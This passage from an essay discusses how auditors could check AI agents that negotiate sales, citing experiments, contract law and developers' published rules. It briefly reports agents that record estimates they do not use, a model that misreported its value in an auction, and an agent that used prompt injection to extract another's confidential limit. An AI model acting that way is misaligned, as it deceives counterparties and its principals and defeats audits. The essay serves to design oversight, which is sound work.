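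To test its estimates, the agent would have to make a few final offers close to them. If it records a 90 percent chance that each of 200 sellers would take $25, and only 100 of them accept that price as a final offer, its estimates are probably too low, though some of the others may have refused out of annoyance. Sellers who accept also get a poor deal, although the auditor could pay them the difference afterwards if they didn't expect it.

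### Does the record describe the real decision?

The agent may also write down a respectable estimate that has no influence on its offers, since language models can bargain profitably without one.

An auditor could do little to check whether a human buyer used the estimate they recorded. With a software agent, the auditor can restart the negotiation from the same point, replace the recorded $20 with $40 and see whether the agent's target price changes. If the agent was using the estimate to split the gain evenly, its target should rise by $10. If the target stays the same, the agent wasn't using the recorded estimate. A developer could also build the agent so that the language model supplies only the estimate and a simple program calculates the price, though the model's messages might still persuade the seller to ask for less.

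Another risk is that somebody rewrites the record after a complaint. To prevent this, the agent can send the seller a cryptographic fingerprint of its figures before the first offer. The seller learns nothing about the principal's limit from the fingerprint, but an auditor can later use it to confirm that the figures are the original ones, because altered figures wouldn't match.

None of this catches a principal who understates his limit to his own agent, because the agent can then apply the standard faithfully and the record will show no violation.

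### Proposals for verifiable negotiation

Agent2Agent, a standard Google announced in 2025 for passing messages and tasks between AI agents, doesn't require the resulting bargains to be efficient or fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding a layer of software between the agents that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation, and can repair it, before the other agent receives it.

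They tried this with two language models, running 30 trials of each condition. Agents that followed a fixed bargaining procedure reached a deal every time, while in free conversation one model reached a deal about 97 percent of the time and the other 93.3 percent. The improvement could easily be chance, since 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 percent. An earlier pass had shown a much larger gap, partly because the software that detected agreements had missed some of them, so software used to audit agents needs to be checked too.

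In a second experiment, which bears more directly on honesty, the models bid in an auction where every bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other did so only once, although its bids were close. An agent may therefore misreport its value even when honesty is its best strategy, just as some students in Parco and Murphy's experiment did despite a bonus for honesty.

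Albayaydh and Zhao could count the untruthful bids because they had written the true values into the prompts. In a private sale, their software could still catch an offer made out of turn or an acceptance that doesn't match the last offer. If it had access to the principal's instructions, it could also block a price above his limit. But it would have no true value to compare with the seller's claimed minimum. A system like this can verify that two agents followed a procedure and calculated the midpoint correctly, but the midpoint is fair only if the figures used were true.

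### What courts compare

Courts have long had to decide whether a bargain was too one-sided to enforce, and they don't try to measure the surplus. Under the American doctrine of unconscionability, a judge can refuse to enforce a contract or clause that was grossly unfair when the parties made it. Judges usually look for both terms that heavily favour one side and a defect in how the parties reached them, such as hidden clauses or a buyer with no real choice.

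In *Jones v. Star Credit Corp.* (1969), a couple on welfare had agreed to pay a door-to-door salesman $900 for a freezer with a retail value of at most about $300. Credit charges, insurance and tax brought the total above $1,200. The New York court found the contract unconscionable and let them keep the freezer for the roughly $600 they had already paid.

The judge compared the price with the market value and did not ask what the freezer was worth to the family. That is a sensible shortcut for something any appliance shop sells. The couple would hardly have agreed to pay $900 if they had known they could get the same freezer for $300, so the gap suggests they lacked information or alternatives. An unusual price for a handmade bicycle with no going rate is much weaker evidence of either.

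American courts also accept a wide range of prices. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, treats a gross disparity in the values exchanged as an important factor, but an inadequate price does not by itself invalidate a bargain. A seller who got 30 percent of the surplus at something near the market price would have no case. Judges look for extreme prices and bad conduct because both sides can offer evidence of them.

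### What developers ask of their agents

Developers' published rules also cover conduct more than outcomes, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires its models to divide a surplus in any particular way. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent for its own models, is largely about whose instructions a model should follow. In the versions published in 2025, text that reaches a model through its tools has no authority of its own, so a seller's agent can't simply order the buyer's agent to raise its offer. OpenAI's honesty rules are mainly about what a model tells its users, and are less explicit about people on the other side of a bargain.

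According to NDTV Profit's summary of the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026), Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers represent clients in negotiations while still respecting fair outcomes. The report relies on two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking, and the company declined to comment, so it is evidence of a discussion rather than a policy.

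The discussion reportedly covers "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, how often an agent should consult its user, and how it can judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming ever more suspicious. Anthropic is reportedly also considering digitally signed documents that would confirm a user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. Colliander compares such a document to a power of attorney.

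There is some basis for suspicion, because in negotiations that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, one agent tried to extract confidential information from another by prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to get the other model to follow them. An agent that follows them could reveal its principal's walk-away value.

Colliander also describes a proposal from Anthropic's report on its book-swapping experiment. American stockbrokers must look for the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. Such a test is feasible because the client can say afterwards whether the agent got his preferences right. But it protects only the client, so an agent could pass it and still leave every seller with $1.

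### Which of these demands could an auditor check?

| Demand on the agent | What an auditor would need | Could it work in real sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Make no false statement about checkable facts, such as other offers | The messages and proof of the facts | Yes |
| Make no false statement about the principal's limit | The messages and the principal's instructions | Yes, if he told his agent the truth |
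| Follow signed instructions and consult the user when required | The signed document and the agent's records | Yes |
| Be considerate | The messages and an agreed definition | Partly, since reviewers will disagree |
| Resist manipulation by other agents | Planted agents that attempt it | Partly, for the kinds of attack the auditor tries |
| Aim for an equal split of the gain it expects | Its estimate, its target and tests that it really uses them | Partly, if the estimates are honest |
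| Give the seller half of the actual gain | Both true walk-away values | No |

An auditor can most easily check demands about what the agent said and whether it followed instructions. Lawyers must meet roughly the same demands under their professional rules, so they are a natural group for Anthropic to consult. But American lawyers hold themselves to a lower standard than Anthropic's constitution sets for Claude on the figure that matters most for dividing a surplus, the client's limit. The bar tolerates false statements about that limit. If Anthropic did too, an auditor could no longer treat such a statement as a violation, even if the principal's instructions and the full transcript proved it false.
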